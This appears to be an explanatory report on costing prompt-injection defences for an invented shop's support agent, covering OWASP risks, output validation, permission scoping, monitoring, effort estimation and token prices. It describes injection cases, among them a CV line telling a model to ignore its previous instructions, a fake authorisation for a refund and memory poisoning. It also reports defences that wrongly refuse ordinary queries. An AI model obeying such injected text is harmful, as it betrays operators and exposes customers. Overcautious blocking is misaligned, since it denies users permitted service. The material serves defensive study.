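# Estimating what security defences for language-model applications cost, and comparing the cost with the risk they remove

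## Risks, defences and costs in an application built on a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Companies build applications on such models to answer customers, summarise documents, write software and carry out office tasks. Text from a stranger can change what these applications do, and nobody yet knows how to remove this weakness. A team that runs one must therefore decide which defences to pay for. A defence, or mitigation, is a measure that makes an attack on the application less likely to succeed or less harmful. It takes work to build, costs money every year, and usually hinders some honest users. To decide whether a defence is worth having, the team must estimate these costs and the loss the defence would prevent, then compare the two.

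As an example, an invented shop uses an agent for customer support. An agent is an LLM application that acts through other software as well as producing text. This one reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and replies. We assume it handles 1,000,000 requests a year.

### How text can steer the application

The shop's agent has four parts. The model produces text. The instructions, which the shop's developers write, describe the job and the refund policy. The retrieved data are what the application fetches for each case, such as the order record or a page of the returns policy. The tools are three functions in other software, which the model can call to look up an order, issue a refund or send a reply. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives details such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary code then carries out the request,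 so the model has no direct contact with the payment system.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such an agent into a loop of six steps. The agent receives the developer's instructions and the user's request. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason about a plan. It then generates a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the loop starts again. A simple refund might take the shop's agent three loops, one each for the lookup, the payment and the reply.

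That accumulating text is the weakness. Developers put markers between the instructions and everything else, but the model processes the whole as one sequence, and an outsider's text can imitate an instruction. Wang and colleagues class developer and user prompts as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted, but all of them sit in the same context and influence the next action. The shop is more exposed than this scheme suggests, because its users are strangers who need only an email address to write to the agent.

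Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never interpret the visitor's input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such solution may ever exist for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. In the article's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

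In a prompt injection attack, text placed in a model's input, often in an email or web page, makes the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. At the shop, it could be a complaint about a late parcel with an added paragraph, disguised as a note from head office, that authorises a refund on somebody else's order. The shop cannot simply stop the agent from reading messages. As Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, an agent must have permission to read an email inbox even though the inbox is also a source of hostile instructions.

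Developers can make injection harder, for instance by training models to give instructions priority over any text in the data that resembles an instruction. David C expects such measures to reduce the risk but not remove it, and advises against using an LLM in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project behind the best-known list of LLM risks, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that attack techniques are improving faster than the models' ability to detect them. His claim is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but both views suggest that a team should budget for some attacks getting through.

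### The risks that matter to the shop

The list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation whose rankings of software weaknesses many security teams use to set priorities. Its current Top 10 for LLM Applications dates from August 2026, and five of the ten entries apply directly to the support agent.

Prompt injection ranks first, as it has in every edition. Sensitive information disclosure is second. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it occurs when an application exposes confidential or regulated data through an unauthorised channel. The shop's agent would do this if it sent one customer another customer's address. Excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third. The term covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated model output, usually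 because the application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, describes an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail but uses a plug-in that can also send it. A malicious email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The shop's equivalent would be a refund tool that accepts any amount on any order.

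Unbounded consumption, up from tenth place to sixth, means that outsiders can trigger model use without effective limits, which can slow or stop the service and run up the bill. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 text emphasises that the attacker spends almost nothing on a message that is expensive to process. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can become dozens or hundreds of operations. A cap on emails per sender would therefore not by itself cap the shop's spending.

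SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists improper output handling last of the ten. The fault is in downstream software that accepts the model's output without adequate checks. For example, the shop's agent could draft a reply containing a hidden malicious script, which the customer's email program then runs. The entry was previously fifth. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent and notes that the entry's scope grew.

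The losses from these five entries overlap. Prompt injection is mainly a method of attack, and the other four mostly describe the resulting harm or the weaknesses that allow it. A single hostile email could exploit an over-powerful refund tool and extract an address in the same reply. A team that assigned a yearly loss to each entry and added them up would count some incidents two or three times.

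A high rank in the OWASP list also does not imply a high probability. For the 2026 edition, OWASP's volunteers collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. This evidence received a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote among practitioners received the other three-quarters. On the incident records alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, and past incidents at well-defended companies do understate what an undefended company would suffer. But a low count could also mean that attackers seldom tried or that victims kept quiet, and we cannot tell which from the count alone. The shop can use the list to decide what to look for, but it will have to find its own estimates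 of probability elsewhere.

### Three kinds of defence

The 2026 list advises developers to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. The shop is considering three defences that fit this advice, called V, P and M.

V is output validation, in which software checks the model's text and proposed actions before they take effect. Plain code can do some of the checks, such as confirming that the order belongs to the person who wrote in and that the refund is no larger than the price paid. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user, validating whatever it passes to other software and encoding its replies so that no browser or mail program runs them as code. Other checks depend on meaning, and for these a team may use an LLM judge, a language model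 that approves or rejects another model's output or proposed action. A judge can catch a reply that is well-formed but wrong, but Wang and colleagues caution that the reliability of its verdicts is hard to ensure.

Permission scoping (P) limits what the agent can reach or do, whatever text the model produces. OWASP's entry on excessive agency recommends measures such as offering fewer tools, giving each tool fewer functions, restricting database access to what the task needs, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that when the agent can access only a single customer's record, fooling it produces "a log entry" rather than a breach. Deciding how strict the limits should be is harder. David C recommends that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Applied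 strictly, this rule would make the shop safer, but it would also remove much of the reason for having the agent, which could no longer issue refunds because customers cannot issue refunds to themselves.

Monitoring (M) means recording what the agent does, flagging what looks suspicious, and having staff review the flags. David C suggests logging enough to identify an attack, potentially the model's full input and output and every tool call, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts and the failed attempts can reveal them. OWASP places logging among the measures that limit damage without preventing it. Some practitioners would give it a larger role. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software firm Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs on every run, and that teams should invest in detecting failures quickly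 and correcting them instead of adding gates. That is reasonable for actions that staff can reverse, but it helps less once a reply has disclosed a customer's address.

Researchers have also worked on retraining the model to resist injection and on monitoring its internal activity for signs of an injection. Seven of the 41 published defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed use these methods. A company that rents its model from a provider can rarely do either, which is one reason the shop's options are limited to the software and staff around the model.

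### What a defence costs, and who pays

V, P and M have four kinds of cost. Build work, the one-off effort to design, integrate and test a defence, is its build cost. Upkeep, running charges and lost function recur every year and together make up its running cost.

The team that develops the application does the work of building in a defence, and the amount of work varies greatly with the defence's design. Of the 41 defences in the review by Wang and colleagues, 22 can be added outside the agent's loop, while 7 require large changes to the agent's structure. The rest need changes to the prompts or a different model.

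Upkeep is the work of keeping the defence correct as the shop and its model change. When the shop adds a product line, revises its returns policy or moves to a newer model, someone, usually the development team, has to update the rules and test them again. If the shop buys the defence from a vendor, the vendor does part of this work and the shop pays for it through the subscription.

The operator pays a defence's running charges, which cover model calls, computing, storage and the time staff spend approving actions or reviewing flags. These charges are common, since 33 of the 41 defences add computation, 18 of those rely on an additional LLM, and 10 of the 41 need a person to take part. Customers also wait longer, and this time is not invoiced.

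Lost function is the ordinary work that the application no longer does, or does worse, because of the defence. The usual measure is the fall in benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the application completes when nobody is attacking it. One source of loss is the false alarm, a legitimate request or action that a defence blocks or flags. The loss affects customers first, through a refused refund or a second email, and later the shop, when staff take over the failed cases or the customer goes elsewhere.

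This last cost is easy to leave out, which can make a poor defence look cheap. Wang and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls by policy, on tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way. The defended agent took only 79% of the undefended agent's time, but this was because it often refused early, and its benign utility fell below 0.3. A budget that included only running charges would have recorded Progent as a saving. The size of the drop may not carry over to the shop, because the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since surpassed, and chose tasks that such defences handle badly. Still, a support agent's work is similar, because whether to refund depends on what the order record contains.

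### What a defence is meant to reduce

Against these costs stands the loss that attacks would cause. Its standard summary is the expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × average loss per success

The chance of success is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. If a shop faced 20 attempts a year and one in ten succeeded, it would expect two successes a year, and its expected annual loss would be twice the average loss per success. This figure is a long-run average, so it doesn't show how losses are spread over time. Two small thefts a year have the same expected annual loss as one theft a decade that is twenty times as large, but a small business might survive only the small thefts.

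The defences reduce different factors of the risk. V mainly lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, by stopping a bad action before it takes effect. P can also lower that chance, by removing the tool an attacker needs, and it limits the loss from each successful attack. M mainly reduces that loss, if somebody reads the flag in time to act on it.

The number of attempts in the formula is also different from the agent's 1,000,000 requests, most of which come from honest customers. The shop does not know how many come from attackers. A validation check that runs on every request costs money a million times a year, but it prevents a loss only when an attack would otherwise have succeeded. A check that costs very little per email can therefore cost more in a year than the thefts it stops, while an expensive one can be worth the money if a single successful attack would be ruinous. Security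 teams often summarise the comparison as the return on control, which is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the defence. To calculate it for V, P or M, the shop first has to estimate what each defence costs and how much it reduces the expected loss.

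## Estimating the work to build and maintain a defence

Estimating the working days needed to build and maintain a defence takes five steps. The team defines the baseline system, lists the work, estimates each item, combines the estimates and records the assumptions.

### The baseline and the list of work

The baseline is the application before the team adds the defence, including its model version, tools, request volume and existing defences. The same defence can take much more work on one baseline than on another. If the shop's agent already stores every tool call, monitoring (M) needs only rules for flagging and a screen where staff review the flags. If it stores none, the team has to build the log first.

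The list of work should cover everything from design to upkeep. For output validation (V), design means deciding which refunds and replies the check should reject. Integration means placing the check between the model's tool call and the payment system, and deciding what a customer sees when it blocks something. The team also needs a test set of ordinary emails and attacks, each labelled with the correct outcome, to measure how many attacks V stops and how many honest customers it obstructs. For the rollout, the team might first run V without blocking anything and log its results, then turn on blocking for a growing share of emails. Upkeep means repeating the tests after every change of model, since the new model may word its replies or fill in its tool calls differently.

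A team can easily forget the test set, the rollout and the upkeep, because a demonstration works without them. It can also count work twice. For example, one collection of attack emails could serve both V and permission scoping (P), so a team that plans to build both should include it in the estimate only once.

### Four ways to estimate an item

Estimation by analogy starts from one finished job that resembles the new one and adjusts for the differences. If the shop once built a check that rejects suspicious discount codes, it could take the number of days that job took and add time for checking the wording of replies. This method is quick, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the two jobs differ.

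In three-point expert judgement, the people who would do the work give three figures for each item: an optimistic one (a), the most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b). The mean is usually calculated as (a + 4m + b)/6. A job can overrun by more than it can finish early, so b is normally further from m than a is, and the mean is therefore higher than m. A group of experts can use the Delphi method, which uses rounds of anonymous feedback to limit the influence of dominant or overconfident participants (El-Ramly, *ACEM*, 2026).

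A parametric model calculates effort from measured features of a project. The best known is COCOMO II, by the software engineer Barry Boehm and colleagues. In the form that appears in *Sequential Model Optimization for Software Process Control* (2019), it is:

effort = a × (EM₁ × EM₂ × …) × KLOC^(b + 0.01 × (SF₁ + SF₂ + …))

KLOC is the size of the software in thousands of lines of code, and a and b are constants, unrelated to the optimistic and pessimistic figures above. Each effort multiplier (EM) raises or lowers the result by a fixed proportion, for instance to allow for an inexperienced team. The scale factors (SF) are part of the exponent, so their effect grows with the size of the software. With an exponent of 1.1, doubling the code multiplies the effort by 2.14. The formula gives effort in person-months of 152 hours.

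*Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) reports that Boehm published the first COCOMO with data from 63 projects and added the scale factors after analysing 161. Even with this broad base, COCOMO is hard to apply to one defence, because V may amount to a few hundred lines of code while most of the days go into test cases and adjustments that a line count doesn't include.

COCOMO II also lacked a factor for security. When Boehm's centre at the University of Southern California set out to add one, it found little agreement on the size of the effect. USC-CSE's *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (2004) cites one estimate that very highly secure software costs eight times as much, another of 3.43 times, and a report of lower overall costs. These figures describe whole systems built decades ago, so the shop cannot use them as a multiplier. The Center for Systems and Software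 Engineering (2020), the successor to Boehm's centre, makes a more useful distinction between security features, which are additional software to build, and security practices, such as trying to break into the system, which vary in scope and rigour. The shop has to build V's code, which is a feature, and decide how many days to spend trying to defeat V before launch, which is a practice.

The fourth method adjusts a new estimate using the results of earlier projects. The team divides the actual days for each finished project by the estimated days, then multiplies the new estimate by the typical ratio. This accounts for delays that nobody would think to list. However, it requires records of estimated and actual days, and a team building its first LLM defence has to take these from other software work. For most teams the practical choice is three-point judgement, corrected by past ratios where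 they exist.

### How far estimates miss

The correction matters because people tend to underestimate how much work their own tasks will take. In *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), the software consultant James Shore says teams are "nearly *always* over-optimistic". That is a practitioner's opinion, but a randomised trial measured an example.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The developers forecast that the tools would cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. At those rates, work that takes 100 hours without AI would be forecast to take 76 hours with it and would actually take 119, an overrun of 57%. Outside experts were further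 off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. A team that wants to learn from its estimates therefore needs time records, because its members' recollections may repeat the original error.

### What AI coding tools change

The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI tools, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new participants, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less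 to 9% more.

METR regards these results as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed did not submit tasks they were unwilling to do without it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts that the true gain is so large.

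Even a large gain in coding output may not shorten a project much. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data from 718 firms up to March 2026. Coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30%, but finished work did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. They attribute the gap to code review, which took longer and more often led to revisions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, where coding activity rose by up to 180% and software releases by 30%. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) also describe their effort shifting from writing code to reviewing it.

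AI coding agents probably save less time on a defence than on most software, because so much of the work on a defence is testing and review. If a defence takes 30 days, 10 of them spent coding, an agent that halves the coding time only reduces the total to 25 days. Reviewers also have reason to work slowly, since a mistake in a security check may stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

Reports of much larger savings need checking. In *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI*, Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026) first calculated that a complete software assistant, built by six students with AI help, would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. They later cut the figure to 9.9 after finding two errors. They had charged the project for each token although the coding tool had a flat monthly fee, and they had valued human work at big-city wages, about 85% above local ones. The corrected ratio still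 depends on a guess, made afterwards, that professionals without AI would have needed 329 hours, compared with the 35.2 the students logged. Neves and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes underestimated effort, so asking a model how long V will take is not a reliable check.

The billing error shows why a team should check how it pays for its tools before adding them to the estimate. El-Ramly cites Anthropic figures of about $13 per developer per active day for typical use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which is a small amount compared with a developer's pay. Heavy autonomous use billed by the token can cost as much as the labour or more, and repeated runs of the same task can differ thirtyfold in the tokens they use. El-Ramly therefore proposes a successor to the labour-based models that adds the costs of model use, human oversight and infrastructure. Its constants don't have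 values yet, so for now a team can use it as a checklist but not to calculate an estimate.

Estimates of effort also go out of date quickly as AI models improve. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a model-training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. This was one narrow task, but a team that postpones a defence by a year should estimate the work again.

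### Cost levels in place of money

A team that does not trust its estimates in days may prefer to rank its options. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, infrastructure, operations and the effect on users. At level 1, one engineer changes some settings, existing services are enough and users notice nothing. Level 4 involves an organisation-wide programme, a new class of platform or hardware, ongoing operational work and significant changes for users. A list of permitted tool calls is typically level 1 or 2. Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions is level 4 because of the staffing it needs.

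They applied the scheme to the design of a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians and draws on medical records. To measure risk, they used the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard. The score rises as an attack becomes easier. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, for example through a stolen login or an infected computer, and then delivers the malicious prompt. An attacker will choose the easiest of the five entry routes, so the first stage gets the highest score among them. The whole attack gets the lower of the two stage scores because it is limited by the harder stage.

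| Defences added to the healthcare assistant | Exploitability of the attack | Cost level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | – |
| Harden one major entry route | 2.84 | 3 |
| Harden all five entry routes | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Add checks on the prompt only | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| Harden all entry routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 2–4 |

Hardening one entry route achieved little because others stayed open. Prompt checks alone did better, possibly for less money. Once the team had hardened every route, adding human approval did not change the score, because the first stage already limited it to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi also examined attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tools, where defending against only the second stage gave the same score of 1.62 as hardening every precondition.

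These reductions come from a model, not from attacks on a working assistant. For instance, Nagaraja and Bahsi judged that cleaning up the input text would change the attack's complexity from low to high, and the formula converted that judgement into 2.22. Their method also leaves logging and alerts out of the score because they limit the damage without making the attack harder. The shop's M would therefore get no reduction.

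The cost levels can rank defences, but they cannot serve as the divisor in a return on control. Level 4 work costs more than level 2 work, but not necessarily twice as much. Suppose hardening all the routes is level 3 and checking the prompt is level 2. Hardening lowers exploitability by 2.27 and prompt checking lowers it by 1.67, so prompt checking appears to give more per level, 0.84 against 0.76. But if level 3 work costs only a quarter more than level 2 work, which the levels allow, hardening the routes gives more for the money.

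The levels are also inconsistent. Hardening all five routes must cost more than the one-route option, because it includes that option's single measure and several others. Yet the table rates it at level 2–3 and the single measure at level 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi choose not to convert the levels into money and suggest that organisations map them to their own budgets, so the shop would still have to estimate the days of work.

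### The shop's estimate

The shop's developers give three-point estimates for V, P and M. All the figures are invented, including the price of $1,000 for a day's work. The shop spreads the build cost over two years and budgets 20% of that cost each year for upkeep.

| Defence | Optimistic, most likely, pessimistic (days) | Mean (days) | Build cost | Build cost per year | Upkeep per year | Annual total |
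|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 15, 25, 65 | 30 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $21,000 |
| P | 10, 20, 60 | 25 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $17,500 |
| M | 20, 35, 80 | 40 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |

For V, the mean is (15 + 4 × 25 + 65)/6 = 30 days. The annual totals leave out running charges and lost function.

V would cost $36,000 instead of $21,000 if the shop replaced its agent after one year, because it would have to recover the whole build cost in that year. The estimate also assumes six days of upkeep a year for V. With three model changes a year, the developers would have two days each time to rerun the tests and repair the rules, which is tight if a new model behaves very differently.

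### Combining the items

The three means add up to 95 days. The most likely figures add up to only 80, so a manager who budgeted with those would probably run short. Smart (2014) points out in *Cost Risk Allocation Theory and Practice* that means can always be added, whether or not the items influence one another.

Percentiles, however, can't simply be added together. A cautious shop may want the 90th percentile, the number of days it has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Smart gives an example with two independent costs whose 80th percentiles are 116.8 and 367.3. These sum to 484.1, but the 80th percentile of the combined cost is only 469.4, because the two costs are unlikely to both run high.

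A common approximation for the standard deviation of an estimate, a measure of its spread, is (b − a)/6. For the shop, this gives 8.3 days for V, 8.3 for P and 10 for M. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 15.5 days. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the 90th percentile of the total near 115 days. If a bad surprise on one defence comes with equally bad surprises on the others, the standard deviations add up to 26.7 days, and the 90th percentile is near 129 days.

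The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. The same developers estimate all three defences, so if they underestimate the work for one, they are likely to underestimate it for the others. The defences also connect to the same order system, and a change of model halfway through would delay all of them. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the 90th percentile is about 123 days. Correlation doesn't change the expected total of 95 days, so it affects how much the shop should hold in reserve but not the average cost. Each day of building adds $700 a year, including upkeep and the spread build cost, so the annual cost is $66,500 for 95 days and $90,300 for 129.

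Even 129 days may be too low, because the normal distribution is symmetrical while the shop's estimates have long upper tails. The pessimistic figures also include only the problems the developers could imagine. If the shop's past software projects had typically taken 1.4 times their estimates, the expected total would be 133 days.

The last step is to record the assumptions: the baseline, the date, the estimators, the coding tools and how they bill, the day rate, the two-year life, the upkeep allowance and the correlation. The shop can then compare the estimate with the result and use the difference to adjust the next estimate. If V takes 45 days instead of 30, and the errors in the two estimates are fully correlated, the shop should raise its estimate for M from 40 days to 58 before starting M.

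## Estimating what output validation costs to run

The $21,000 a year that the shop has estimated for output validation (V) leaves out running charges and lost function. Over a year, these come to:

running charges and lost function = (requests × extra tokens per request × price per token) + (legitimate requests blocked × cost of handling each) + cost of delay

Providers set separate prices for input (the text sent to the model), output (the text it produces) and cached input (text the provider has recently processed and stored for reuse). To calculate the token charge, OpenAI multiplies each token count by its rate and adds the results. The shop should count only blocked requests that would have succeeded without V, because the agent would have failed to answer the other emails anyway.

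### Fixed rules and calls to a model

V can do much of its work with ordinary code. A schema check confirms that a tool call has the right fields in the right form, such as a refund amount that is a positive number. An allowlist permits only listed values, such as links to the shop's own website. Escaping encodes replies so that nothing in them runs as code. These checks add no tokens and almost no delay unless V sends a rejected draft back to the agent, when the shop pays for a second attempt.

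Even a rule that uses few tokens can be expensive if it blocks honest users. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. One defence, a perplexity check, blocks text that is improbable according to a language model. It added few tokens and barely changed scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, but the models refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries with the check in place, compared with 2% to 3% without it. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that such rules are the safest default for general-purpose assistants. At the shop, a rise of 41 percentage points would send 410,000 more emails a year to staff. If each blocked request costs $4 to handle, as the shop assumes, the total would be $1.64 million a year.

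Checks that depend on meaning need an LLM judge, which uses tokens, so the cost depends on how much text the judge receives and how often it runs. In the same tests, SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model repeatedly on altered copies of a prompt, increased delay and energy use by more than 400% on one model. Self-Defend, which has a model examine each request before answering, refused 4% of ordinary queries on Llama 3.1 and 68% on Mistral, so the shop cannot rely on a false-alarm rate measured on a different model.

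### Token prices

The shop assumes that V adds 3,000 tokens to each request, at $2 per million tokens. For 1,000,000 requests a year, that is 3 billion tokens, which cost $6,000. Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices show that $2 per million is realistic for a mid-range model. OpenAI's prices below date from September 2026 and apply to prompts of ordinary length.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 3 billion input tokens |
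|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, gpt-6-luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-6-sol | $2 | $10 | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $12,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $24,000 |
| gpt-6-astra | $10 | $50 | $30,000 |

The most expensive model costs a hundred times as much as the cheapest, so the choice of judge affects the bill far more than a modest error in the token count. Prices also change quickly. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Pricing*, from October 2026, lists the small model, Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens, ten times the price of its successor.

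The $6,000 is the charge if all 3,000 tokens are input. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on every model in the table, so if the judge used 300 of the 3,000 to explain its verdict, the charge would rise to $8,400. A judge that answers only "approve" or "reject" avoids most of that increase, but its errors are harder to investigate.

Caching lowers the cost. Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and on most models a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If 2,000 of V's 3,000 tokens are fixed instructions and refund rules, and emails arrive around the clock, caching would cut the yearly charge from $6,000 to about $2,900, including the cost of storing the text again every five minutes. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. The batch discount suits repeated tests after a model change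 better than live checks, because the agent cannot act until V has finished.

### What researchers have measured

Some of the most thorough checks rerun the agent to see why it proposed an action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that pauses the agent whenever a tool returns outside text. It repeats the next step with altered versions of the user's request and the returned text, without carrying out any action. If the proposed action disappears when the returned text has no embedded instructions, the defence attributes the action to those instructions, removes them and lets the agent continue.

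The test of overhead on legitimate traffic ran the model Qwen3-Max on 97 attack-free tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The average time per task rose from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds, and the average number of model calls rose from 4.49 to 8.04. Token use rose 2.51-fold, from 4,654 to 11,698. At $2 per million tokens, the extra 7,044 tokens per request would cost the shop about $14,000 a year.

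Failed tasks could cost much more than the extra tokens. The undefended agent completed 83 of the 97 tasks and the defended one completed 78. If the defence made the same share of the shop's emails fail, five in 97, and each failure cost $4 to handle, the yearly cost would be about $206,000, almost fifteen times the token charge. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, so this figure is not a forecast for the shop, and a test with 97 tasks is too small to give a reliable estimate of the largest item in the budget.

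Wang and colleagues measured eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, where the undefended agent used about 4,507 input and 466 output tokens per task. Task Shield, which asks a model whether each action serves the user's request, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent and used 1.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden and compares the actions from the two runs, took 1.9 times as long and used 2.1 times the input tokens and 1.5 times the output tokens. At gpt-6-sol prices, the additional tokens would cost about $15,000 per million requests for Task Shield and $13,000 for MELON. More than half of Task Shield's added cost would come from its 808 extra output tokens, and the rest from its 3,521 extra input tokens.

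Simpler measures, such as marking the boundaries of outside text or repeating the instructions after it, kept time and tokens within about 8% of the baseline. They preserved utility but gave negligible protection. Apparent savings in such comparisons call for caution, as with Progent, which was fast because it refused early. A small trained classifier that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested needs no extra call to a large model, but it raised false alarms on 64% of legitimate tasks with Qwen3-Max.

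Published results can also depend on who ran the test. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports little loss of ordinary function from its defence, which reruns the agent after weakening the instructions in outside text. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AttriGuard, it intervened in 21% to 26% of honest tasks, against 2% to 5% for their own defence, AgentSentry. The two groups used different models, so both results may be correct, but each group's defence looks best in its own comparison. The shop should treat a developer's false-alarm rate as optimistic until it has tested the defence on its own emails.

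### The cost of delay

An extra 21 seconds, the delay AgentSentry adds, hardly matters to someone who expects an email reply within a few hours, so the shop sets its cost of delay at zero. That assumption would fail if the shop used the same agent in a live chat. If the extra wait made one customer in a thousand abandon an order worth $20 in profit, the shop would lose $20,000 a year, more than three times V's token charge.

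Developers can reduce this delay by running several checks at once or using a faster model. Anthropic also sells faster output from Opus 5.5 at twice the normal price. When testing V, the shop should record the slowest replies as well as the average, because a few very long waits can drive customers away even if most replies are prompt.

### Keeping the baseline fixed

Each of these costs is the difference between an agent with a defence and one without it, so any other change between the two runs distorts the result. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, aimed to isolate the defence's effect on honest traffic and found that an earlier version of the study had failed to do so.

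Bhowmik tested defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later retrieves as fact. The agent saved memories while going through 150 turns of each of five long conversations, then answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran every arrangement three times and used gemini-3.1-flash-lite for both the agent and the defences' checks. No conversation contained an attack, so every blocked turn or discarded memory was a false alarm.

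| Defence | What it does | Extra tokens | False alarms per decision | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Searches each turn for eight patterns typical of injections | 0% | 0% | +0.7 (includes zero) |
| Provenance | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | 0% | 0% | +0.8 (includes zero) |
| Anomaly detection | Asks the model whether each turn is suspicious | 1.5% | 0.4% | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
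| Reranker | Asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four | Combines the checks | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

The token overheads are far smaller than AgentSentry's, largely because each check sends the model only a single turn or memory, while AgentSentry repeats whole steps of the agent's work. A percentage also depends on the size of the original bill, which was already large in Bhowmik's agent because the model processed every turn to extract memories. The shop should therefore estimate V's tokens directly rather than multiply its current bill by a published percentage.

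No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimate. The reranker's result is compatible with a loss of 2.6 points. For the shop, a loss of that size would mean 26,000 failed requests and $104,000 a year, more than twice V's entire budget. Bhowmik also does not count the gain from anomaly detection as a benefit, because blocking one turn changed which memories the agent stored afterwards, and such differences can change the score by themselves. Provenance never blocked anything, because the conversations contained no information about origin, yet accuracy in one conversation still changed by 9 points.

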